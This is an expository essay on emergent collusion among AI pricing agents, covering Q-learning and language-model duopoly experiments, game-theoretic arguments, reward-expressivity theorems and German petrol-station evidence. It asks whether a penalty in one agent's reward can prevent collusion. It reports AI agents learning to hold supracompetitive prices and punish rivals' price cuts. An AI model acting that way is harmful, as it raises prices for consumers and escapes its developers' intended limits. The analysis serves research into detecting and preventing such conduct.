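# Why emergent collusion cannot be expressed as a penalty in any single agent's reward

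## How independent pricing agents come to charge high prices

A pricing agent is a program that sets a seller's prices and revises them based on the profits they bring. Such programs are common. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, in which more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted pricing tools built on generative AI.

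In simulated markets, two such agents can settle on prices well above what competition would produce. Each pursues only its own seller's profit, they cannot send each other messages, and nobody has told them to cooperate. Economists call a price above the competitive level supracompetitive, whatever its cause. When independently trained agents reach such prices without instruction or communication, it is usually called emergent collusion.

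A developer might try to stop its own pricing agent from colluding by adding a penalty to the agent's reward, the number it learns to maximize, which here is profit. The penalty would subtract from the reward whenever a stated condition held, such as the price rising above a threshold. Developers have reason to want to know whether this would work, since blaming the software is unlikely to satisfy an antitrust authority. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official at the US Department of Justice, as saying in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

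According to one argument, no penalty in a single agent's reward can prevent collusion, whatever condition the developer picks to trigger it. On this view, collusion consists of all the rivals' strategies together, so it cannot be found in any one agent's conduct, and a price is too high only relative to a competitive price that nobody observes. But when Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, subtracted expected legal damages from the profits of language-model pricing agents, their prices in a simulated market fell close to the competitive level. Understanding either side takes a little game theory.

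### Two sellers and two prices

*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2018) describes about the smallest market in which the problem arises. Two firms simultaneously choose either a high price or a low one. If both choose the high price, each earns 3. If both choose the low price, each earns 2. If their prices differ, the cheaper firm takes most of the customers and earns 4, while the other earns 1.

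Suppose the firms play this game once. If its rival prices high, a firm earns 4 by pricing low and 3 by pricing high. If its rival prices low, it earns 2 by pricing low and 1 by pricing high. Pricing low is better in both cases, so both firms do it and earn 2 each, although they would earn 3 each if both priced high. Both firms pricing low is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone.

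Economists usually take this one-shot equilibrium as the competitive benchmark, the price that would hold if sellers did not coordinate. It need not equal cost, because, as Harrington points out, a firm may have enough market power to price profitably above cost on its own.

When the same two firms compete repeatedly, with no known last round, each firm's strategy becomes a rule that sets a price for every possible history of past prices. The pair of rules is the joint strategy profile. If neither rule depends on history, a high price today has no effect on the rival's later prices, and the only equilibrium is still low prices in every round. High prices can last only if the rules make tomorrow's price depend on today's.

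The discount factor, δ, determines how much future profit matters. It is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit of profit received next period. With δ = 0.8, a dollar next period is worth 80 cents today, and a dollar the period after that is worth 64 cents.

The best-known rule that makes history count is grim trigger. A firm using it starts with the high price and keeps to it as long as both firms have always priced high. After a single low price from either side, it prices low for ever. Suppose the rival uses grim trigger. A firm that goes along with the high price earns 3 in every period, which is worth

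3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A firm that undercuts earns 4 once. From then on the rival prices low, the best reply is to price low as well, and the firm earns 2 per period:

4 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 4 + 2δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both profit totals by (1 − δ) shows that keeping the high price is at least as profitable as undercutting when 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + 2δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. In general, the threshold for δ is the extra profit from one period of undercutting (4 − 3) divided by the drop from undercutting profit to competitive profit (4 − 2). Any two firms that value next period's profit at least half as much as today's can hold the high price this way, and neither gains by leaving the arrangement.

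Harrington also considers a gentler rule that punishes cheating for a fixed number of periods and then returns to the high price. This can work too, but it requires more patience. With these profits, one period of punishment is too weak for any δ below 1, because the 4 + 2 from cheating equals the 3 + 3 from keeping the price high before discounting. Two periods are enough once δ + δ² reaches 1, at a δ of about 0.62.

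Charging low prices forever is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, however patient the firms are. The same payoffs and the same patience can therefore support either high or low prices, depending on how each firm would respond to a price cut. When grim trigger works, neither firm cuts its price, so the price record contains only high prices from both firms.

### The market in the experiments

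Most of the experiments use a market with more prices and smoother demand but the same tension inside it. Two sellers offer similar, though not identical, products. Seller i charges pᵢ, its rival charges pⱼ, and seller i's share of the potential buyers is

qᵢ = e^((a − pᵢ)/μ) / [ e^((a − pᵢ)/μ) + e^((a − pⱼ)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) ].

This is logit demand, and the market is a logit duopoly. Here a is the quality of each product, a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing, and μ measures how different the two products seem to buyers. When μ is near zero, the products are interchangeable to buyers, and a firm that undercuts its rival even slightly takes the whole market. Each firm's profit per period is (pᵢ − c)qᵢ, where c is the cost of one unit. The standard values are a = 2, c = 1, μ = 0.25 and a₀ = 0.

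Two prices frame everything that happens in this market. The Nash price of the game played once is about 1.473, and the monopoly price, which maximises the two sellers' joint profit, is about 1.925; Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, state both. The Nash price comes from a condition that Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, write out, and which in the symbols above reads

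p* = c + μ [ 1 + 1 / (1 + e^((p* + a₀ − a)/μ)) ].

The price appears on both sides of the equation, so we find it by trial. Putting 1.473 into the right-hand side gives a bracket of about 1.89, and 1 + 0.25 × 1.89 is about 1.473, the price we started with. Competitive sellers in this market therefore charge 47% over cost, simply because each product has some buyers who prefer it to the other.

The demand formula also gives the profits that correspond to Harrington's four numbers. When a rival charges the monopoly price, a seller's most profitable undercut is a price of about 1.66.

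| Situation | Profit in the two-price game | Profit in the logit duopoly |
|---|---|---|
| This seller undercuts, the rival stays high | 4 | 0.412 |
| Both charge the high (monopoly) price | 3 | 0.337 |
| Both charge the low (Nash) price | 2 | 0.223 |
| This seller stays high, the rival undercuts | 1 | 0.201 |

The payoffs fall in the same order, so the same arithmetic applies. Grim trigger sustains the monopoly price when δ is at least (0.412 − 0.337) / (0.412 − 0.223), or roughly 0.4, the threshold Calvano and colleagues report. The agents in their main experiment had a δ of 0.95, well above that, so collusion was feasible, but feasibility alone does not mean that a program starting from nothing would find it.

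### Agents that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards, and comes to favour the actions that earned higher rewards. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation. In a pricing game, a policy is a strategy in the sense above, because it sets a price for each history the agent can remember.

Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, builds the policy from a table. The table has a row for each state (in the pricing experiments, usually the two prices of the previous period) and a column for each price the agent could charge. Each entry Q(s, p) estimates the total discounted profit from charging p in state s and then pricing as well as possible. After every period the agent revises the one entry it has just used:

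new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [ π + δ × (largest entry in the row for the next state) ].

Here π is the profit just earned, and α, the learning rate, sets how much weight the new experience gets. Most of the time the agent charges the price with the largest entry in the current row. Occasionally it picks a price at random to test alternatives, and it does this less often over time.

Harrington's profits show how such an agent can learn to avoid price cuts. With δ = 0.95, earning 3 for ever is worth 60 and earning 2 for ever is worth 40. Suppose both sellers have been pricing high, the agent's table gives 60 both for staying high and for undercutting, and the agent undercuts in a random experiment, earning 4. If the rival responds with low prices from then on, the next state is worth only 40. With α = 0.15, the entry for undercutting drops to 0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × (4 + 0.95 × 40)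 = 57.3. The agent then stays with the high price, and repeated trials of undercutting would lower the entry towards 42. But if the rival keeps pricing high, the next state is still worth at least 60, the entry climbs towards 61 or more, and the agent takes up undercutting. The reward function is the same in both cases, and only the rival's response differs.

Nisan and Zerah attribute Q-learning's capacity to collude to this foresight. An agent that judged each price only by the current period's profit would take the 4 every time. Nisan and Zerah prove that two agents from a broad class of learners without such foresight end up near the Nash price in the logit duopoly.

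### The founding experiment

Calvano and colleagues put two Q-learning agents into this duopoly. Each agent chose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from a little below the Nash price to a little above the monopoly price. The state was the two prices from the previous period, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 states and each agent's table had 3,375 entries. They ran 1,000 sessions for every setting of the learning parameters, and normally stopped a session once each agent's highest-valued price in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 periods.

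They measured the result with a collusion index computed from profits, which is 0 at the Nash outcome and 1 when the two sellers together earn the full monopoly profit. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, the average index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. It was about 0.85 in the combination they studied most closely. The price grid may account for a little of this, because it does not contain the exact Nash price, and sellers at the nearest available price above it would already score about 0.12. That effect is far too small to explain the whole result.

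Other studies compute the index from prices, and the two versions are easy to confuse. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents and got 0.668 on a price-based index. This is much the same level of collusion, even though the number is lower. A price two-thirds of the way from Nash to monopoly is about 1.775, and two sellers who both charge it collect about 87% of the extra profit they would earn at the monopoly price, because profit changes little near its peak.

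Calvano and colleagues tested whether prices were high only because the agents had learned badly and were overlooking a profitable price cut. They first varied the conditions that collusion needs. When they lowered δ to 0.35, a little under the grim-trigger threshold, the profit index fell to 0.16. When they removed the agents' memory, so that neither could respond to what its rival had done, profits fell to only slightly above what the price grid alone would explain. They also checked whether each agent's final policy was a best reply to the other's. In about half the sessions of the main experiment, both policies were best replies along the path the agents actually followed, and in the others they were usually close.

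In their best-known test, the experimenters waited until the agents' prices had settled, then forced one agent to cut its price for a single period to the level that would earn the most against its rival's current price. After that, the agent set its own prices again. On average, the rival cut its price in the next period, a short price war followed, and both agents returned to their original prices, in most cases within five to seven periods. For example, when the settled price was 1.78, the rival first cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, which is still above the Nash price. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the agent that made it, typically by 3 to 4%.

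After a small forced price cut, both prices fell below the level of the cut before they recovered, which persuaded Calvano and colleagues that they were seeing punishment. We wouldn't expect prices to overshoot like this if they were merely drifting back to their resting point.

The agents never learned grim trigger in these sessions. Agents that experiment at random will sooner or later undercut by accident, and under grim trigger one accident keeps both agents' prices low for a long time. Harrington describes an earlier version of the experiment with only two prices, in which the agents did learn grim trigger in 9.2% of cases. They learned one-period punishment in 43% and settled on plain competition in 18.3%.

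Adding sellers weakened the effect but did not remove it. The average profit index was 0.64 with three agents and 0.56 with four. The index fell further, from 0.85 to about 0.20, when the experimenters matched agents that had finished learning with partners from other sessions, but it rose again as the new pairs adapted to each other.

Several researchers have since disputed that these results show learned punishment. Most directly, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirm that a one-period price cut is rarely profitable but find that a better-planned deviation usually would be. Another objection is how long the agents take to learn. With moderate exploration, a session took 850,000 periods on average to settle, and den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) conclude in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm's objective.

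That objection is strong against Q-learning but much weaker against newer software. Fish and colleagues had large language models, which were already trained, set prices and told them in everyday language to maximise long-run profit. The models reached supracompetitive prices in the same kind of duopoly, in runs of only 300 periods. The finding held with the much more capable GPT-5.2, but it does depend on the model and on the wording of the instructions. Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found average prices above the Nash price in 76% of runs under one set of instructions, and in 29% under another that mentioned the extra sales a lower price can bring.

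### What counts as collusion

Whether any of these agents colluded depends on the definition, and there are two in circulation that pull in different directions.

Harrington defines collusion as firms' use of strategies that embody a reward-punishment scheme, which rewards a rival for keeping to the supracompetitive outcome and punishes it for departing. High prices result from collusion under this definition but are not part of it. Government regulation can push prices above the competitive level without collusion, and a single firm can set a supracompetitive price on its own, although it will lose money by doing so while its rivals price competitively. A colluding firm causes its rivals to price high by making their future profits depend on doing so. Harrington adds that causing something requires neither intent nor understanding, so the definition applies to software as well as managers.

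Under the looser definition, which Fish and colleagues adopt from a 2024 paper by Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn, algorithmic collusion occurs when learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes that no human designed them to produce. The four say they chose a broad definition because they thought a precise one was premature. The meaning is still unsettled. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) count at least three different phenomena that go by the name, including high prices between agents that have no memory and so cannot punish anyone.

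The choice between these definitions determines what a reward penalty has to detect. Under the outcome definition, it has to detect a price above the competitive one, regardless of how the agent would respond to a price cut. Experimenters know the competitive price in the logit duopoly is 1.473 because they wrote the demand formula, which no developer can do for a real market. Under Harrington's definition, two pairs of sellers could charge the same high prices while only one pair colluded, and a penalty based on price alone would not distinguish them. The penalty would have to detect how each seller responds to the other, including responses to price cuts that may never happen.

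## Why collusion is a property of the agents together

A penalty can respond only to information it receives. With a penalty added, seller i's reward for one period is

rᵢ = πᵢ(pᵢ, pⱼ) − λ × C,

where πᵢ is profit, C is 1 when the developer's condition holds and 0 when it does not, and λ sets how much a breach costs. The developer can pick any condition, but has to state it in terms of something the program can look up or calculate.

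### What a penalty can read

| What the condition might refer to | Does the developer of one agent have it? |
|---|---|
| The agent's own current price | Yes |
| The agent's own past prices | Yes, from its own records |
| Rivals' prices | Often, where sellers post prices publicly |
| The agent's own policy | Yes, by inspecting it or by testing it on invented price histories |
| Rivals' policies | No, because rivals' prices show only how they reacted to what has actually happened |
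| The competitive benchmark | No, except in a simulation |

The agent's own sales could also go on the list, but they add little, because in the logit duopoly an agent that knows the demand formula can work out its rival's price from its own price and sales.

The developer lacks the two items that matter most, the rivals' policies and the benchmark. Whether sellers are colluding in Harrington's sense depends on all their policies, and whether a price is supracompetitive depends on the benchmark. The argument against reward penalties is that nothing else on the list can replace either one. The two-price game proves this for the rivals' policies.

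### The same policy with different rivals

In that game a seller earns 3 when both price high, 2 when both price low, 4 when it undercuts and 1 when it is undercut. Four pairings of simple policies give these results:

| Seller 1's policy | Seller 2's policy | Prices | Seller 1's profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Grim trigger | Both high for ever | 3, 3, 3, … |
| Grim trigger | Always low | Seller 1 high and seller 2 low once, then both low for ever | 1, 2, 2, … |
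| Always high | Always high | Both high for ever | 3, 3, 3, … |
| Grim trigger | Always high | Both high for ever | 3, 3, 3, … |

Suppose the penalty depends only on seller 1's policy. It is then a function f that assigns a number to each policy, and f(grim trigger) is the same whoever the rival is. If that number is positive, the rule penalises seller 1 even when its rival always prices low and prices are competitive from the second period on, which is a false positive. If the number is zero, two grim-trigger sellers can charge high prices forever without penalty, which is a false negative. No choice of f avoids both errors, because the two markets differ only in seller 2's policy and f does not depend on that policy.

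Some real pricing algorithms behave like this. *Learning to Collude in a Pricing Duopoly* proves that if two firms independently run a certain algorithm, their prices converge to the level that maximises their joint revenue, provided both firms profit from that. Against a rival using one of several more ordinary pricing methods, the same algorithm converges to the best response to the rival's final price. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), simulated duopolies reached clearly supracompetitive prices only when both sellers ran an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, which favours prices whose profits might still turn out to be high. Pairs of different algorithms ended near the Nash price. A developer who tested the upper-confidence-bound algorithm only against other designs would have seen little to penalise.

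### The same prices from different policies

Suppose the penalty is instead a function g of the full recorded price history, both the agent's own prices and its rival's. Two grim-trigger sellers produce the same history as two sellers that always price high, so g assigns both pairs the same penalty.

The two pairs nevertheless respond very differently to undercutting. A seller with δ of at least 1/2 gains nothing by undercutting a grim-trigger rival, while a seller that undercuts an always-high rival earns 4 in every period. The always-high pair keeps its prices up only because neither seller has tried cutting them, so it has no reward-punishment scheme that g could detect. Adding profits to g's inputs would not help, because prices determine profits.

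Even a penalty based on both seller 1's policy and the full price history can misidentify collusion. If seller 1 uses grim trigger, the history shows the same high prices whether its rival also uses grim trigger or always prices high. Neither seller gains by undercutting if both use grim trigger, but seller 1 could earn 4 in every period by undercutting a rival that always prices high.

This proof holds only if prices never change. A single accidental price cut distinguishes the pairs, because the grim-trigger sellers drop to the low price while the always-high seller keeps its price high. Learning agents make such cuts frequently early in training, so a penalty based on price histories can use some evidence of how agents respond, but there is less of this evidence as the agents stop experimenting.

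The proof also matters less under the looser definition of collusion, which depends only on outcomes. Both pairs then count as colluding, so the only information g needs is that the high price is above the competitive benchmark.

### What no Markov reward can express

A theorem from reinforcement learning bears on this question, though it may not settle it in general. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks a designer can convey to an agent through reward alone. It considers one agent in an environment with finitely many states and actions. The agent's reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

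A task can be described as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. A reward expresses the first kind of task if every acceptable policy earns the maximum total from the starting state and every other policy earns less. Abel and colleagues prove that for each of the three kinds, there is at least one task in some environment that no Markov reward expresses.

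Two of their examples carry over to pricing. In the simpler one, two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, so they earn the same total under every Markov reward. The same happens in the two-price game if seller 2 always uses grim trigger and seller 1's state records whether anyone has cut the price yet. Seller 1 could use grim trigger or always price high. These policies differ only after a cut, and no cut ever happens, so every Markov reward gives them the same total.

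The other example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the ones that choose a different action in each state. Its counterpart in pricing is the rule that a seller may charge any price as long as it does not respond to its rival. Suppose the state is the rival's last price, which varies at random between high (h) and low (l). Seller 1 has four policies, each written as its price after h followed by its price after l. The rule allows HH and LL, which ignore the rival. It rejects HL, which copies the rival's last price, and LH, which does the opposite.

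Let R(s, p) be the reward for charging p in state s, and let w(s) be the discounted number of times that state s occurs. Seller 1's price does not affect the rival's, so the weights are the same for all four policies. Adding up the totals V gives

V(HH) + V(LL) = w(h)[R(h, H) + R(h, L)] + w(l)[R(l, H) + R(l, L)] = V(HL) + V(LH).

If both accepted policies earned more than both rejected ones, the left side would exceed the right, which is impossible. So a Markov reward of this kind cannot discourage responsiveness while leaving the seller free to choose its price level. It can only favour particular prices in particular states.

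The theorem establishes little more than this. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that Abel and colleagues give a counterexample for each kind of task but no general conditions for when a task is expressible. Many pricing tasks clearly are expressible. For example, a reward of 1 for charging the Nash price and 0 for anything else expresses the task "charge the Nash price". Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that takes a finite environment and a task, and either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

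The theorem also treats the rival as a fixed part of the environment, but a rival that is learning is not fixed. Another result in the same paper is closer to the pricing problem. Some tasks can be expressed by a reward in each of several environments separately, but no single reward expresses them in all of those environments. Each policy the rival might use gives seller 1 a different environment, so a developer who does not know the rival's policy may have no single reward that works for all of them, even if a suitable reward exists for each. This too is only an existence result, and it assumes that the same policies are acceptable in every environment, whereas in the grim-trigger example, whether the policy is harmful depends on the rival.

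The theorem does not cover rewards that depend on the agent's history or its policy. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) uses such a penalty, which grows with the difference between an agent's policy after a rival's price cut and its policy otherwise.

### Agents that meet strangers

The proofs show that one policy can produce competitive prices with one rival and high prices with another, but not whether trained agents do this. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by training 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents for two million periods, then freezing their policies so that the agents no longer learned or experimented. With their original partners, the agents scored 0.669 on the price-based collusion index, averaged over all 225 possible starting states. In 2,000 random matchings of agents from different pairs, the index fell to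 0.134, and prices were below the Nash level in 7.4% of the matchings.

Strangers did no better when their original pairs had settled on the same price, scoring 0.138, so being used to different prices does not seem to explain their failure to coordinate.

Calvano and colleagues took the price war that follows a forced price cut as evidence of punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also reexamined this result by forcing one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level instead. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival responded by cutting its price, on average from about 1.78 to 1.51, and prices then returned to their earlier levels. A seller that was enforcing high prices would seem to have little reason to retaliate against a rival for raising them.

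They acknowledge that a punishment rule may react to any departure from the usual price, including an increase. Their stronger evidence is about the return to the original prices. Once both policies are frozen, the last two prices determine the next two, so every pair must eventually settle at fixed prices or repeat a cycle. In 914 pairs, all 225 starting states led to the same fixed prices or cycle. Prices in those pairs would recover from any disturbance, so their recovery after a price cut is little evidence of why the agents responded to it.

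They then calculated how much an agent could gain by deviating. With the partner's policy fixed, an agent faces an ordinary decision problem with 225 states that can be solved exactly. The best plan raised the agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and both agents were already doing as well as they could in only one pair. They also tested a one-period cut to whichever price earned most against the rival's current price. This lost money in 92% of pairs, with an average gain of 0.035 followed by losses of 0.208. So the partner's response deters a brief undercut, but not a longer deviation that takes the response into account. The agents had stopped experimenting and never found the better plan.

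Some of that 17.5% may come from stopping the training too early. In five pairs trained until they met the stopping rule of Calvano and colleagues, the average gain was 10.4%. That is a small sample, and all of these results come from Q-tables in a single simulated market. The collusion index was also lower with 200 possible prices (0.23) than with 15 (0.64).

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the high prices are a convention that belongs to the pair and not to either agent alone. I would put more weight on the deterrence they found than their title does, but the conclusion about pairs holds up well. It also makes a penalty on one agent's policy harder to design than the grim-trigger example suggests, because these policies contain no simple rule to look for. The Q-table could have held such a rule, since grim trigger punished as it should when the researchers wrote it into the same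 table by hand. But when the trained agents played against a grim-trigger rival that began by pricing high, 77% undercut it within four periods and set off permanent low prices.

*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) had already found the same collapse with a grid of 20 prices. When frozen agents whose training differed only in the random seed were paired, they charged Nash prices on average, and more rounds of play did not bring the high prices back. When the new rival also had different costs from the old one, the profit-based index fell by 72% on average. The paper attributes the collapse to overfitting, meaning that each agent had learned responses that worked only with its training partner.

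Two of their other results are evidence against this. When they let the agents resume learning, fairly high profits eventually returned, so a test on frozen agents can understate the profits agents would reach in a live market. The recovery was so slow that they doubt a firm could wait for it. They also trained agents that could see their own last price but not their rival's. In markets with higher costs, those agents also reached high profits, and they kept almost exactly the same profits against rivals they had not trained with. Such an agent cannot punish a rival, and it charges a high price whichever rival it faces. Its high price is a property of the single agent, although Harrington would not call it collusion.

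These experiments changed partners after training. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) varied partners during training. Their pre-registered experiment used agents that set prices from a Q-table. Some agents kept one partner throughout, while others were reshuffled among three partners. Keeping the same partner raised profits by 0.27 of the gap between Nash and monopoly profit (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35), and the effect was positive in all twenty paired runs.

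Agents trained with a permanent partner lost 0.18 on the same scale when partners were swapped after training. The loss was 0.33 when agents could see their rival's prices and only 0.02 when they could not, which fits what Eschenbaum and colleagues found.

Arslan and colleagues also give a reason to be careful about the word "convention". In a version with plain Q-learners, agents with a permanent partner lost 0.28 when they met strangers, while agents that had been changing partners all along lost 0.18. The difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the collapse that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report may therefore be the ordinary effect of facing an unfamiliar rival. This changes little for the developer of a penalty, because the same policy still leads to different prices with different rivals.

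### German petrol stations

German petrol stations provide some evidence from a real market too. They have had to report every price change to a public register in real time since 2013, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that in local markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all the stations adopted such software.

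For markets with two stations, the working paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), reports margins 3.2 cents per litre (about 38%) higher where both stations had adopted the software than where neither had. Margins did not change where only one had adopted it. They also did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode, so the software does not seem to have raised margins just by predicting demand better. A developer that checked its product only where the competitor still set prices by hand would have found no increase to penalise.

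The study's main weakness is that nobody outside the industry knew which stations had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these three measures changed within four weeks, which was true of about 30% of stations. Stations that choose to adopt may also differ from the rest, so they used the share of adopters within each station's brand to isolate the effect of the software. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, describe a later version that used four measures. About 20% of stations counted as adopters in that version, and margins were still almost 40% higher where every station in a small market had adopted.

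The reason margins rose is less clear. The increase began about a year after both stations adopted the software, as we might expect if the programs were slowly learning to avoid competition. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. That could be punishment or simple price matching. The study also cannot establish whether neighbouring stations bought their software from the same supplier, which might itself have coordinated their prices.

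### Reading the scheme from the code

One objection is that a program's strategy, unlike a manager's, is written down. Harrington bases his proposal for competition law on this difference. A human reward-punishment scheme exists only in the managers' heads, so courts look for evidence that the managers communicated. An investigator can read a pricing program's code, or feed the program data and see what prices it sets. Clark and Ershov make the same point.

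The objection defeats the argument from price records. A single query about what seller 1's program would charge after a price cut is enough to tell grim trigger from always-high. A Q-learning agent's policy is a table that anyone with access can read in full. A language model has no such table, but its developer can test it on invented price histories.

Reading the code does not solve the other problem, because it reveals only one of the two policies. A program that uses grim trigger may be keeping prices high, or it may be facing a rival that always prices low. Developers could penalise grim trigger wherever it appears, since a seller can do without it. This rule is reasonable, and close to the outright ban on certain pricing algorithms that Harrington proposes. But it forbids a type of policy whether or not anyone is colluding, so its merit depends on how many competitive policies it would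 also forbid.

Learned policies are also much harder to interpret than grim trigger. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared each trained agent's response to its rival's last price with the response that would earn the most in a single period. The correlation averaged only 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across individual agents. When tested, an agent appears to punish a forced price cut, but it also appears to punish a forced increase. The researchers needed both policies to find out what two agents' responses actually deterred.

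### Where the argument claims too much

Taken literally, the claim that no penalty in one agent's reward can prevent collusion is false. Detecting collusion may require both policies, but in a duopoly either seller can prevent it alone. Suppose both sellers use grim trigger, and seller 1's developer subtracts x from its reward in every period in which it charges the high price. Going along now earns seller 1 3 − x per period. Undercutting still earns 4 once and 2 per period afterwards, so it becomes the better choice when

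3 − x < 4(1 − δ) + 2δ, or x > 2δ − 1.

With δ = 0.95, any penalty above 2δ − 1 = 0.9 makes seller 1 undercut, so the arrangement is no longer an equilibrium. Since 2δ − 1 is always below 1, the developer could choose a large enough penalty without knowing anything about seller 2's policy, but it had to know which of the two prices was too high.

A penalty can depend on rivals' prices as well as the agent's own conduct. Ordinary profit already does, because a seller's sales depend on what its rivals charge. Sivachandran and Paleja propose a penalty that uses both the agent's policy and its rival's past prices. Applying it requires deciding which of the rival's prices count as defections. They note that the cooperative prices may not be observable while the agents are learning, and that the Nash equilibrium, which could be used instead, is hard to compute in general.

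The penalty is therefore limited by what the developer can observe. A developer that knew every seller's policy and the competitive benchmark could write a penalty that applied only to collusion, as researchers can in a simulation. A developer with one agent in a real market has to penalise something else that it can measure, and accept the resulting errors.

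## Why the competitive price is a counterfactual

When sellers coordinate, nobody charges the competitive price, so a developer cannot look it up. It is a counterfactual, the price sellers would have charged if they had competed, and somebody has to calculate or estimate it. This is difficult because the price depends mostly on factors outside the agent's own seller.

### What determines the competitive price

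Consider seller 1 in the logit duopoly. If it raises its price slightly, it earns more on each of its q₁ sales but loses some of them, and each lost sale costs it the margin p₁ − c₁. Sales fall at the rate q₁(1 − q₁)/μ, so the gain and the loss cancel when q₁ = (p₁ − c₁) × q₁(1 − q₁)/μ. Garra rearranges this first-order condition to give the seller's best price. For two sellers whose costs may differ, the conditions are

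p₁ = c₁ + μ / (1 − q₁)

p₂ = c₂ + μ / (1 − q₂).

The competitive prices are the pair that satisfies both equations at once. Seller 2's cost does not appear in seller 1's equation, but it affects p₂, and q₁ depends on both prices.

With both costs at 1, each seller serves 47.1% of potential buyers and charges 1.473. Now raise seller 2's cost to 1.4 and change nothing about seller 1. While seller 1 still charges 1.473, seller 2's best price is 1.730. Some of its customers move to seller 1, which can now afford to charge more, and whose best reply is 1.584. Seller 2 then goes a little higher, and the adjustments settle at 1.597 for seller 1 and 1.759 for seller 2. At those prices the demand formula gives shares of 58.1% and 30.3%, and both conditions hold:

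1 + 0.25 / (1 − 0.581) = 1.597

1.4 + 0.25 / (1 − 0.303) = 1.759.

Seller 1's competitive price has risen by 8% although its product, cost and software are the same as before. A developer who still used 1.473 as the benchmark would give Seller 1 a price-based collusion index of 0.27. A profit-based index would be even further off, because Seller 1 now earns 0.347 per period, more than the 0.337 it would have earned by charging the full monopoly price alongside a rival with a cost of 1.

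The same two equations, with a third added for a third seller, show how far other changes move the benchmark:

| Change to the standard market | Seller 1's competitive price |
|---|---|
| None | 1.473 |
| Rival's cost rises from 1 to 1.4 | 1.597 |
| Seller 1's own cost rises from 1 to 1.4 | 1.759 |
| Both costs rise from 1 to 1.4 | 1.818 |
| Products seem more different to buyers (μ rises from 0.25 to 0.3) | 1.546 |
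| A third, identical seller enters | 1.370 |

The rival's cost affects a seller's competitive price a little under half as much as the seller's own cost does. Entry also changes the competitive price, even when the entrant is not trying to compete. In one of Garra's treatments, a third seller drew its price at random from a narrow band around 1.473. The competitive price for the other two fell to about 1.389 and their joint monopoly price to about 1.563. A seller that kept charging 1.473, the competitive price before entry, would then be almost halfway between the new competitive and monopoly prices.

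The competitive price also depends on what sellers know. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of hotels in a business district that all know demand is higher during the week. Competing hotels will all charge more on a Tuesday than on a Sunday, and an observer who did not know the weekly pattern would have the wrong benchmark on both days.

Because the competitive price depends on costs, a collusive price can look competitive. Two sellers with costs of 1 that charge the monopoly price of 1.925 are charging what competing sellers with costs of 1.53 would charge, so the two markets cannot be distinguished by price alone.

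### Choosing among benchmarks

The one-shot Nash equilibrium gives a single price in the logit duopoly, but other markets are less obliging.

Suppose each firm in Harrington's two-price game has limited capacity, so that undercutting earns 2.5 instead of 4. A firm whose rival prices high now does better by pricing high as well (3 against 2.5), and a firm whose rival prices low still does better by pricing low (2 against 1). Both firms pricing high is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, and so is both firms pricing low, so "the one-shot Nash price" no longer identifies a single price. If the lower price were the benchmark, two firms pricing high would count as charging supracompetitive prices even though neither could gain from a price cut and neither was threatening the other.

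Repeated pricing causes a different difficulty. In 1988 the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole analysed two sellers of an identical product who take turns setting their prices. If the sellers set prices once and simultaneously, competition would push the price down to cost. When they take turns and are patient enough, one equilibrium is a cycle in which they undercut each other step by step until the price is close to cost, then one of them returns to a high price and the undercutting starts again. The average price is above cost, even though at almost every step a seller is cutting its price to win customers, as competing sellers are expected to do.

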